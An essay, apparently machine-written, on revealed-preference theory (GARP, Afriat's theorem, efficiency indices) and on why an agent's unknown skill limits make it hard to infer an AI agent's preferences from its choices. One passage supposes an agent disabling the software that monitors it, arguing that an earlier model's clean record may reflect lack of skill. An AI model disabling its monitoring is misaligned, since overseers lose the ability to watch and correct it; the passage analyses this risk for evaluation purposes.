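# Inferring an Agent's Preferences from Its Choices When Its Skill Limits What It Can Do

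## What an observer needs to know to read a preference from a choice

Revealed preference is the inference that someone likes the option they chose at least as much as any other they could have taken. Economists have used the idea since the 1930s, mostly to study shoppers, because an observer can look up a shopper's budget and the prices they face. An AI agent's preferences are harder to infer because what it could have done depends partly on its skill, which observers seldom know.

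A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs in a loop until it considers a task complete. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug, and it returns a working patch without tests, the small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. The developer would have liked some tests. The agent may place no value on them, it may be unable to write a usable one for this code, or it may be able to write them and prefer to have them, but not enough to justify the time and computation. The developer receives the same files in all three cases, so can't tell from the patch which explanation is right.

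Patches often come without tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed code changes) in Java projects and found that about 40% did not change test code, whether or not an agent had taken part.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to the imagined one. The researchers compared six models on the same 500 bug reports from Python projects, under a prompt that recommended testing edge cases and left the rest to the model. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of late 2025, wrote new test files for only 12 of the 500 and solved 71.8% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% and solved 74.4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write at least one test file, it went from none to some on 93.2%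 of the tasks, so it had been able to produce them before. This doesn't show how good the tests were, and the count leaves out checks that the model ran without saving a file. With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues, the same number as before, and used 19.8% more output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. It may have skipped test files at first because it saw no worth in them, or because it saw some worth but not enough to justify the extra tokens.

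### Options, preferences and policies

An *option* is something a chooser might do. Say the developer has three in mind: the patch alone, the patch with tests, and no patch. The *choice* is the option the agent takes, here the patch alone. The *feasible set*, or menu, contains all the options the agent could have taken in that situation. The developer doesn't know whether it includes the patch with tests.

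The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone. If a reviewer thinks an agent's patch would have been better with tests, that preference is the reviewer's, not the agent's. It is comparative because it ranks one item against another. Some philosophers hold that only creatures with minds have preferences. Even on that view, a machine's behaviour can fit a ranking of options, and the inference needs only such a ranking.

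*Utility* is a number that represents the ranking. If the agent prefers the patch alone to the patch with tests, any two utilities represent that preference as long as the patch alone has the larger one. Utilities of 2 and 1 work as well as 200 and 1, because the size of the gap has no meaning on this reading of utility.

An observer needs to describe the options in enough detail to include the time each one takes. For a slow agent, "the patch with tests" is really "the patch with tests, twenty minutes later". An agent might include tests if they took no extra time, but leave them out because they take twenty minutes. Both this agent and one that is indifferent to tests could have included them and chose not to, whereas an agent that can't write tests never had that option. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because a lack of skill may be why the tests take twenty minutes.

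One patch is one choice, while a *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, write it as π(a | x), the probability of action a given input x. "Write test files when told to, and otherwise almost never" is a rough description of GPT-5.2's policy in the experiment above. A *reward function* states numerically how good each outcome or action is for the agent, and formally represents its goal. For a coding agent, it might add points for a working patch, add a few more for tests, and subtract some for every token. Adding these up for each finished option gives the agent's ranking of the options. This reward function is distinct from the score that a company uses to train a model, since an agent may come out of training pursuing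 something other than what the score measured. That possibility is one reason to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour.

### External constraints and skill limits

Two kinds of limit can make an option unavailable to an agent. An *external constraint* comes from the situation, such as prices, rules or walls. The developer's repository may block changes to the test folder, or the machine may lack the software for running tests. A *skill limit* is a limit on what the agent itself can plan, calculate, perceive or execute. An agent that cannot work out the correct output cannot write the line that checks for it.

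A rough way to tell an external constraint from a limit of skill is to imagine a more skilled agent on the same job. The locked folder would stop that agent too, but it might well work out the correct output. Some limits depend on both the constraint and the agent's skill. A cap of 50,000 tokens is an external constraint, but it rules out tests only for an agent that needs more than 50,000 tokens to write them.

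*Skill* is whatever determines the second sort of limit, and the *skill-limited set* contains the options or policies that remain after accounting for those limits. More skill adds options to this set and takes none away. Changing a taste or disposition has no such one-way effect. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures dispositions of AI models, such as risk-seeking, with a statistical model in which either too much or too little of a trait can hurt performance. If too much never hurts, the model reduces to the standard one for capability.

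Fields use different terms for the set of options open to an agent. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) uses "feasible set" for the full list of alternatives and "choice set" for the part of it from which a person actually picks. In its account, the choice set can depend on outside forces, such as advertising, and on processes inside the chooser, such as how long the person searches. Whatever it is called, the narrower set is the one that matters for reading preferences, because an option that the agent could not have produced was as unavailable to it as one that the rules forbade.

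Records usually exist of an agent's external constraints but not of its skill, which an observer cannot simply infer from success and failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a given occasion. A child may fail a test of understanding other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A language model's result may likewise depend on the format of the prompt or on how much text came before it.

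General evidence about coding agents helps a little. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that tests added by agents caught 68.1% of deliberately planted bugs, while the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%. This is good evidence that coding agents can write useful tests in general, but it doesn't show whether this agent could have written one for this piece of code.

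### Identification, and what happens without it

More patches will tell the developer what they want to know only if that quantity is *identified*, meaning that the available kind of data, if plentiful enough, would fit only one value of it within the assumed model. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, asks roughly whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population from which our data come.

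The simplest failure occurs when two unknowns affect the data only through their product. *Parameter Redundancy in Discrete State-Space and Integrated Models* (Cole and McCrea, 2016) discusses a model of the lapwing, a wading bird, in which the number of young per adult and the share of young that survive their first year affect the yearly counts of birds only in this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the counts put the product at 0.5. One chick per adult with half surviving would fit, and so would two chicks per adult with a quarter surviving. Fifty more years of counting would give a more exact estimate of the product but would not narrow down either factor.

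The counts still rule out some values. Survival cannot exceed 1, so each adult must produce at least 0.5 young. If ornithologists also know that adults never average more than two young, survival must be between 0.25 and 1, but the counts give no reason to favour any value in that range. This is *partial identification*, in which the data narrow the unknown to a range or set of values without fixing it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the aim as finding every value that could have generated the observed data under the assumptions one is willing to make. The range depends heavily on those assumptions. Without the ornithologists' limit on young, survival could be anything above 0, up to 1.

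Narrowing the range to a single number requires another kind of data. If first-year survival were 0.4 in a separate study of ringed birds, each adult would have to produce 1.25 young. Cole and McCrea show that a model combining several types of data can make every parameter estimable, even when no single type is sufficient.

An agent's record of patches is like the bird counts. How often the agent attaches tests depends on how often it can write them and how often it chooses to when it can. An observer could estimate the overall rate precisely from a thousand patches, but a low rate could still mean either that the agent often can't write tests or that it often chooses not to.

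### When the rejected option was out of reach

The basic rule for inferring preferences from choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent chooses X from some set that also contains Y. The rule assumes that the agent picks what it considers best, which an agent that plans badly may fail to do. Even if the agent plans perfectly, the observer needs to know that Y was in the set. Economists can usually show this from prices. For example, a shopper who paid eight dollars for one basket could have bought the six-dollar basket instead. (With many such purchases, they can also check whether the choices are consistent with one another, using a condition called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP.) An observer has no similar list of prices for working out what an agent is able to do.

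Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a robot that watches a person shop. The shop stocks two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging; the other is cheaper, duller, and holds more peanuts. The person notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes that the person saw both, and wrongly concludes that this customer likes flashy packaging, paying more, and getting fewer peanuts. In this example the person failed to notice an option, but Freedman and colleagues point out that an observer may also assume the chooser has capabilities it lacks. In the worst case they describe, the robot infers the opposite of what it should.

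Wrongly including an option on the menu is worse than wrongly leaving one out. If the developer leaves out an option that was open to the agent, the rule gives fewer conclusions, but they are all still true. Including an option that the agent could not have taken makes the rule give an unsupported conclusion. This mistake is also harder to discover. The agent may eventually take an option that the developer left out as impossible, which would reveal the omission. But the agent will never take an option that really is impossible, so the developer may never notice that it was wrongly included.

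The developer's three options (the patch with tests, the patch alone, and no patch) can be strictly ranked in six ways. How many of these rankings the agent's choice of the patch alone rules out depends on which options were feasible. If all three were, two rankings remain possible, both with the patch alone on top. If the agent could not write tests, it was choosing between the patch alone and no patch, so three rankings remain possible. The agent prefers the patch alone to no patch, but the patch with tests could rank anywhere, including first. If the agent could return only the patch alone, all six rankings remain possible, because an agent that ranked tests first would have returned the same patch as one that ranked them last, however often the choice was repeated. Barseghyan and colleagues treat this one-option case as the extreme at which a choice depends entirely on the menu and reveals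 nothing about preferences. A developer who does not know which of these menus the agent faced cannot rule out any of the six rankings.

### Why the difference matters for AI systems

The remedy for an agent that doesn't write tests depends on whether it is unwilling or unable. If it is unwilling, the developer has to change what it pursues, by instructing it or by rewarding tests in training. If it is unable, it needs practice, better tools, or replacement by another model, and a stricter instruction may only produce worthless tests. A developer who mistakes unwillingness for inability wastes effort trying to give the agent a skill it already has.

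The stakes are small with missing tests, but larger when the behaviour is harmful and has not yet occurred. An agent that has never tried to disable the software monitoring it may have no inclination to do so, or it may not know how. Everitt and colleagues complain that work on AI safety has often measured how strongly a system pursues a goal by how well it achieves it, which mixes pursuit with ability. This also makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If the agent abstained because it lacked the skill, this is the one-option case again. The next version may gain the skill through further training or access to new tools, and the old version's clean record would then be no reason to expect the new one to refrain.

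## How known budgets and consistency tests reveal preferences

Prices and spending determine which baskets a shopper could have bought. A single purchase cannot contradict the assumption that the shopper chose the best of these, but several purchases together can if some imply that the shopper prefers one basket to another and the rest imply the opposite.

### From Samuelson to Varian

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, when he asked what purchases must look like if a consumer always picks the best affordable basket. His partial answer, the *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP), requires that if one purchase reveals a preference for basket x over basket y, no other purchase may reveal the reverse. WARP compares only two baskets at a time, so a shopper who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x can still satisfy it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules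 out loops of any length, and showed that utility maximisation places no further restriction on purchases.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, note that both economists assumed an observer who knows the entire demand function, which is what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data. In 1967, Sydney Afriat started from a finite list of purchases and found the exact condition under which some utility function fits them, along with a way to construct one. The condition is slightly looser than Houthakker's because it lets the shopper be indifferent between bundles. Hal Varian later named it GARP and supplied a full proof and a fast algorithm for checking it. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, also showed how to recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming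 a particular formula for utility.

### Direct, strict and indirect revealed preference

Let xₜ be the bundle (the list of quantities) that the shopper buys on occasion t, and pₜ the list of prices on that occasion. The amount spent is pₜ·xₜ, the sum of each price times its quantity. Likewise, pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle bought on another occasion s would have cost at the prices of occasion t.

Economists call xₜ *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning the shopper could have afforded xₛ but chose xₜ. The relation is *strict* if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ, meaning xₛ would have cost less than xₜ. It is *indirect* if a chain of direct comparisons links the two bundles. For example, xₜ may be directly revealed preferred to xᵤ, xᵤ to xᵥ, and xᵥ to xₛ.

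GARP requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₛ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to xₜ. A loop of revealed preferences violates GARP if any step is strict, but not if every step is an exact tie, since a shopper may like all the bundles in the loop equally.

Suppose a shop sells tea and coffee. In the first week tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and a shopper buys 2 units of tea and 4 of coffee, or (2, 4). In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys (4, 2).

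| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (1, 2) | 10, bought | 8 |
| Week 2, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10, bought |

In week 1 the shopper bought (2, 4) even though (4, 2) was cheaper, so (2, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to (4, 2). Week 2 reveals the opposite preference. The choices therefore violate GARP, and they also violate WARP because the loop has only two bundles. The shopper's behavior is odd because each week they buy more of whichever drink is more expensive.

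### Afriat's theorem

For any finite list of purchases at known prices, Afriat's theorem makes the following conditions equivalent:

- Some utility function fits the purchases, in the sense that no affordable bundle ever has higher utility than the one bought. The function must be *locally nonsatiated*: arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the shopper likes more.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
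- There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ, one pair for each purchase and with every λₜ above zero, such that for all pairs of purchases t and s, Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
- A continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits the purchases.

In the inequality, Uₜ and Uₛ are the utilities of the two bundles, and λₜ is the utility of one more unit of money on occasion t. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more xₛ would have cost than xₜ on that occasion, and is negative if xₛ was cheaper. So the utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most the utility of the extra money. If xₛ was cheaper, its utility must be lower than that of xₜ by at least the utility of the money it would have saved.

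The tea and coffee purchases give U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both multipliers are positive.

Now suppose the shopper had favoured the cheaper drink, buying (6, 2) in week 1 and (2, 6) in week 2. Each purchase still costs 10, but the other week's bundle would have cost 14. The inequalities become U₂ ≤ U₁ + 4λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 4λ₂, which hold when both utilities are 0 and both multipliers are 1. With these numbers, Afriat's construction defines the utility of any bundle x as the smallest of the values Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). The utility of a units of tea and b units of coffee is therefore the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10. Both purchases have utility 0, and no bundle the shopper could have afforded in either week has a higher utility.

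### What follows from a pass

Utilities of 0 for the first bundle and 3 for the second also satisfy the inequalities, and so do 3 and 0. So one fitting utility function ranks (6, 2) above (2, 6), another ranks it below, and a third ranks them equally. The purchases don't reveal which ranking is right because neither bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other. Data that pass the test therefore fit a family of utility functions, which may differ on any comparison the budgets didn't test. The theorem also shows that finite data of this kind can't distinguish a chooser with a concave utility function from one without, because whenever any nonsatiated function fits, a concave one does too.

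The family can still help predict the next choice. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, forecasts a new choice as the set of all bundles that would keep the record consistent. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a decision-maker's reward or utility function from its behaviour.) Suppose the shopper above, who chose (6, 2) and (2, 6), has 8 to spend in a third week when both drinks cost 1. Both earlier bundles would then cost exactly 8, so whatever the shopper buys is revealed at least as good as each of them. Buying less than 2 units of coffee would complete a loop, because that bundle would have cost under 10 in week 1, when the shopper chose (6, 2) instead. The same argument applies to tea. The forecast is therefore between 2 and 6 units of each drink, and the data cannot narrow it further.

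Passing a GARP test is no evidence that the chooser computes a utility function. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, generated the histories of 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 purchases of three goods. Their program splits the budget at random, keeps the resulting bundle if the history so far still satisfies GARP, and otherwise draws again. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits each history, but the program never calculates or stores one. That fit may be all an observer needs to forecast choices, but almost any process could have produced them.

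### The efficiency index

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single slip among dozens of purchases is enough to fail it. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how badly a record fails, the *critical cost efficiency index*. Given a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ, so for e = 0.9 the rejected bundle must have been at least 10% cheaper than the chosen one. Lowering e discards comparisons and eventually breaks every loop. The index is the highest e at which GARP holds (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

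In the tea and coffee example, the shopper spent 10 each week and the rejected bundle cost 8. A comparison counts only when 8 ≤ 10e, that is, when e is at least 0.8. When e is above 0.8, both comparisons are strict and the choices violate GARP. At exactly 0.8 they become ties, which GARP permits, so the index is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, show exactly how this number measures overspending. For any increasing, continuous utility function the shopper might have, at least one purchase could have yielded the same utility for about 20% less. In the example, one of the two bundles must be at least as good as the other, and it cost 8 in the week when the shopper bought the other. There is also a utility function for which the possible saving is no more than 20% in any week. In the example, one such function is the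 smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. It gives both purchases a utility of 8, and the cheapest way to reach 8 in either week costs 8.

Many empirical papers describe an index of 0.8 more loosely, as a consumer wasting 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that nobody has specified what the consumer could have had for less. One possibility is the same bundles, bought at better times. If the tea and coffee shopper had swapped the two purchases between weeks, they would have spent 16 instead of 20, saving 20%. But in Echenique's example, where the index is also 0.8, swapping saves 35%. The consumer spends 1 in each of two periods, but the first bundle would have cost 0.8 in the second period, and the second would have cost 0.5 in the first. Discarding either comparison breaks the loop, so the index reflects only the smaller of the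 two budget cuts that would do this, which is 20%.

For a similar reason, the index is a poor guide to which of two people is more consistent. Echenique describes Alice, who follows one preference in nine periods out of ten and a very different one in the last, and Bob, who alternates between the same two preferences. Both score 0.8. An alternative by Houtman and Maks, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand also survey, is based on the largest set of purchases that are consistent with each other, which would include nine of Alice's ten purchases and five of Bob's. An observer who wants to know how often a chooser departs from a stable goal should use a count like this, and use Afriat's index to measure how costly the worst departure is.

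### Where the known budget and "more is better" come in

The inference from prices rests on two assumptions with different roles. One is that the observer knows the budget, which is used in the comparison pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. The observer counts xₛ as feasible solely because this inequality holds. It would still hold if the shop had run out of coffee, or if the chooser had been unable to obtain xₛ for any other reason, a possibility that *What choices reveal when the feasible set is unknown* covers.

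Economists usually take the amount a shopper spent as the budget, so they don't need to know how much money the shopper had in total. This is safe because anyone who spent 10 could have bought something that cost 8. Polisson and Quah add that a researcher often sees only part of someone's spending, such as groceries. Even then, it is reasonable to expect the shopper to buy groceries of a given quality as cheaply as possible, since that leaves more money for everything else.

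The assumption that more is better turns "at least as good" into "strictly better". If xₛ would have left some change, the shopper could have bought xₛ and a little extra. The shopper chose xₜ instead, so xₜ is at least as good as that larger bundle and therefore strictly better than xₛ. Without this step there would be nothing to test, because a chooser who is indifferent between all options could have produced any record, as Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2014) observe in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*.

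The step also depends on being able to spend the change. *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space* (Polisson and Quah, 2012) considers goods sold only in whole units. At prices (4, 3), a shopper buys (1, 2) for 10 when (2, 0) would have cost 8. At prices (5, 2), the shopper buys (2, 0) for 10 when (1, 2) would have cost 9. These choices violate GARP, yet a shopper who always wants more could have made them. The cheaper bundle would have left change of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, too little to buy another unit of either good, so the two bundles may be equally good. This explanation doesn't apply to the tea and coffee shopper, whose change is 2 each week, enough for another whole unit of either drink.

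Polisson and Quah make GARP applicable again by assuming that the shopper can spend the change on some other good, divisible into small amounts. A shopper who is indifferent between two bundles would then buy the cheaper one. Similarly, when an AI agent with a token allowance returns a result that used more tokens than one it rejected, this shows a strict preference only if the agent had another use for the extra tokens.

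### The power of a test

Some sets of budgets can't produce a violation, whatever the chooser does. Suppose the first week's prices are still (1, 2) with a budget of 10, and the second week's prices are (2, 1) with a budget of 25. Every bundle that uses up the first budget costs at most 20 in the second week, and no bundle that uses up the second budget is affordable in the first. The two budget lines never cross, so no pair of purchases can form a loop.

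The *power* of a test is the probability that an inconsistent chooser fails it. A common version, due to Bronars, is the probability of failure for someone who spends the whole budget at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. For the original tea and coffee budgets of 10 and 10, one third of each line lies inside the other budget. The random shopper fails if both choices fall in those thirds, which has a probability of 1/9, so passing is only weak evidence of consistency. Raising the second budget to 19 makes the lines cross near a corner, and the probability drops to about 1.6%.

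Demuynck and Hjertstrand recommend a measure called *predictive success*, which combines power with the share of real choosers who pass. It is the pass rate of real choosers minus the rate at which random choosers would pass. If every real shopper passed the test with two budgets of 10, predictive success would be only 0.11, because eight out of nine random shoppers would pass too.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that adding goods makes a consistency test easier to pass, even though the chooser has more to keep track of. In their example with two budgets and two goods, 82% of random choices satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises this to 95%. More generally, if the number of purchases stays fixed, price ratios stay within bounds, and relative prices keep varying, the share of random choices that satisfy GARP approaches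 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

This is because a loop requires each bundle in it to have been affordable when the chooser bought another. Crawford and Tian show that any loop must include a bundle that was affordable when prices, relative to the budget, were higher on average across the goods than when the chooser bought it. That is possible only if the bundle leaned heavily towards goods that were cheap on that other occasion. Random spending often leans that way with two goods, but with fifty it spreads out, much as a long run of coin flips comes out close to half heads, and the bundle costs too much to complete the loop.

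Random choosers often pass consistency tests at ordinary numbers of goods. In simulations with price variation matched to the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households, over 90% of them passed a test with ten purchases and nine goods. With 50 purchases, the share reached 95% by 20 goods. Fewer passed with a fixed set of budgets that Choi and colleagues used in experiments, 60% at 20 goods against 99% with the simulated grocery prices. More passed with an adaptive design, which makes each new budget just large enough to afford the previous bundle. At ten goods, 97% passed under this design, against 77% with the simulated prices. Under this design, a single extreme change in relative prices can push the next budget line so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others.

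Further assumptions about preferences can restore the test's power. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of random choosers satisfy GARP. At most 7% pass if the observer also assumes that the goods fall into six groups of four, and that the shopper's trade-offs within a group don't depend on what they buy outside it. But a shopper may then fail only because the observer grouped the goods wrongly.

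Real people often fail powerful tests. In an experiment by Ahn and colleagues, 154 people each divided a budget of 100 between three goods 50 times, at prices that the experimenters varied widely. Aguiar and Kashaev checked the data and found that only 20 people satisfied GARP over all 50 budgets. The average efficiency index was 0.870. Fifty budgets make 1,225 pairs, any one of which can contain a violation, so a person can fail after choosing sensibly nearly every time. Even so, with a pass rate of 13%, the predictive success of exact utility maximisation here cannot exceed 0.13, however high the test's power.

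The other 134 people were probably not choosing at random. Aguiar and Kashaev trained Amazon's general forecasting model, Chronos-2, on their artificial GARP-consistent histories, then used it to predict the real choices. Its errors were 31% smaller than those of the version without this training for the next choice, and 17–18% smaller when forecasting 5 to 15 choices ahead. This suggests that approximate consistency is a useful description of people who fail the exact test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, though, because the model could also have learned from the artificial histories that spending adds up to the budget.

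### Feasible sets without prices

Prices produce straight budget lines because giving up one unit of coffee always frees the same amount of money for tea. Skill limits seldom produce straight lines, because an agent's tenth test for a piece of code may take far more effort than its first, or work on one task may make a related one easier.

Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, extend the theorem to curved feasible sets, including ones that bulge inwards. They describe the feasible set on occasion t with a function gₜ, which is zero or negative for feasible bundles and positive for all others. The function must be continuous and increasing, so that anyone who can produce a bundle can also produce less of everything in it. The chosen bundle must lie on the boundary, where gₜ(xₜ) = 0. Then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ whenever gₜ(xₛ) ≤ 0, GARP rules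 out the same loops as before, and Afriat's inequalities become

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ gₜ(xₛ).

With shop purchases, the boundary condition holds automatically because the observer sets the budget equal to the amount spent. For an agent, the condition is an assumption, and it fails if the agent does less than it could have, perhaps to save tokens. The observer would then have to count the saved tokens as one of the goods.

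Replacing a curved budget limit with a straight line can make consistent choices seem to violate GARP. Suppose an agent does two kinds of work, in amounts a and b. On the first occasion it can manage any combination with a² + b² ≤ 100, and it delivers (6, 8). On the second it has more time, which raises the limit to 116, and it delivers (10, 4). These choices are consistent, because (10, 4) requires a limit of 116 and was out of reach on the first occasion. An observer who knew only the agent's rate of trade-off around each choice might draw a straight line through that choice at that slope. The lines would be 6a + 8b = 100 and 10a + 4b = 116. Each bundle comes to 92 on the other's line, so each seems to have been available when the agent chose the other. GARP then seems to fail, with an efficiency index of 0.92, because the first line wrongly puts (10, 4) within reach.

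Forges and Minelli use the straight-line version to test whether any *concave* utility function fits the choices when the feasible set is convex, as it is here. A chooser with such a function likes any mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. The agent's two choices fit the utility function a² + b², under which every point on the boundary is equally good, but they fit no concave one. Concavity can't be tested with straight budgets, but it can with curved ones, so it is a substantive claim about the agent that an observer shouldn't assume for convenience.

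Many of an agent's options don't come in quantities. Nishimura and colleagues allow any collection of menus and replace "more is better" with a *dominance order*, a list of the cases in which one option is clearly better than another for any chooser. Suppose that finishing the same work sooner always counts as better. On one machine, a coding agent can deliver a plain fix in 10 minutes or a tested fix in 25, and it chooses the plain one. On another, it can deliver a plain fix in 8 minutes or a tested fix in 30, and it chooses the tested one. No option appears on both menus, but the choices still conflict. The first choice implies that the agent likes the plain fix in 10 minutes at least as much as the tested fix in 25, which dominates the tested fix in 30. The second implies that it likes the tested fix in 30 minutes at least as much as the plain fix in 8, which dominates the plain fix in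 10.

Nishimura and colleagues call the absence of such loops *generalized cyclical consistency*. They prove that it holds exactly when some complete ranking respects the dominance order and puts each observed choice at the top of its menu, possibly tied. If the dominance order is empty, a ranking that ties all options always qualifies, so the test can fail only if the observer assumes in advance that some options are better than others.

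An observer can identify a chooser's ranking from choices across enough known feasible sets. Forges and Minelli show that if the observer could see every option the chooser would accept from every set in the class they study, and the choices were consistent and favoured more over less, exactly one ranking would generate them. They also show that a finite record can approximate this ranking more and more closely as the observer adds sets in a regular way. Seeing one choice from each set would not generally be enough, because someone who is indifferent between two options might pick the same one every time.

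All these extensions require the observer to know the feasible set, and Krishnamurthy describes the functions gₜ as "known to the analyst". Each gₜ can be the largest of several constraint functions, so the method could include both an external constraint and a skill limit if the observer could write both down. The observer may be able to do this in Krishnamurthy's main application, a radar that adapts its signal to the target it is tracking. The observer flies the target and treats its manoeuvres as prices. Krishnamurthy assumes the radar estimates the target's position with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, and derives the radar's budget from the equations for the filter's error, but no comparable equations exist for what a coding agent can write.

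## What budget tests on language models show

An experimenter who asks a language model to divide 100 points between two goods knows almost exactly which options the model had. The question states the budget and the prices, and the model chooses an option by naming it. Writing "70 points on A" is no harder than writing "30 points on A", so skill has little effect on which options are feasible. Skill may still affect which option the model picks, because comparing them takes some arithmetic.

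### GPT-3.5 and two goods

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. In each run, the model made 25 choices at randomly varied prices. The researchers did 100 runs with each of four pairs of goods and ran a parallel experiment with 347 people. They then presented the same budgets to the model in two other ways. One version stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and the other listed 11 possible splits for the model to choose from.

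| Goods | GPT-3.5 runs satisfying GARP | Average efficiency index, GPT-3.5 | Same, people | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

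In the original format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people. The test was also powerful, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that the test covered only two goods and fairly few budgets, and suggests richer tests, which are cheap to run on a language model. Adding goods alone would weaken the test, so it would also need more budgets.

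Chen and colleagues also estimated a utility function for each pair of goods, with one number for the weight on the first good and another for the curvature. For GPT-3.5, the weight was always between 0.501 and 0.512, and the curvature between 0.466 and 0.520. People's weights ranged from 0.513 to 0.735. If both of GPT-3.5's numbers were exactly 0.5, its utility from a units of one good and b units of the other would be √a + √b, up to rescaling. It would then divide its points between the goods in proportion to how many units of each a point buys. For example, if a point bought three units of A or one of B, it would put 75 of 100 points on A and 25 on B.

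The original prompt stated prices in this form, as the number of units per point. GPT-3.5 may therefore have split the points in proportion to the two numbers it was given, whatever the goods were. Choices made by that rule always satisfy GARP, even if the model has no preferences about meat or tomatoes.

### What a low score can come from

A chooser with a stable goal can fail the test by misreading prices, so the drop after rewording doesn't by itself show unstable preferences. Suppose the chooser wants as many units as possible, and takes "4 points = 1 unit" to mean four units per point. In the first round, A costs 2 points per unit and B costs 4. The chooser thinks B is cheaper and buys 25 units of it for 100 points, when 25 units of A would have cost 50. In the second round the prices swap, and it buys 25 units of A for 100 points, when 25 units of B would have cost 50. These choices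 violate GARP, with an efficiency index of 0.5.

Something like this may have happened to GPT-3.5. When the task was to divide money between oneself and a stranger, the rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity went from −0.95 to +0.27 after the rewording, so the model tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. When the task involved risky assets, the correlation went from −0.98 to −0.05. In the baseline design, Chen and colleagues asked the model questions about the task, and it answered them correctly every time. Determining whether the model misread the reworded prices or had unstable preferences would require the same check with the new wording.

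They suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" for unfamiliar prices and "all or nothing" for listed options. This can only be part of the explanation, because either habit would pass GARP if the model stuck to it. Always spending half the points on each good maximises the product of the two quantities. Always picking the first option on the list, if that option puts everything into one good, fits a chooser who cares only about that good. To fail, the model must have switched between rules or made other mistakes.

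### Later models and assigned roles

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the tasks with risky assets and with money for oneself and a stranger. Two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had average indices between 0.994 and 1.000. Two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored between 0.953 and 0.994. Listing the options (21 in this study) no longer had a significant effect on the larger models, but with risky assets it lowered Llama's index to 0.853 and Qwen's to 0.902.

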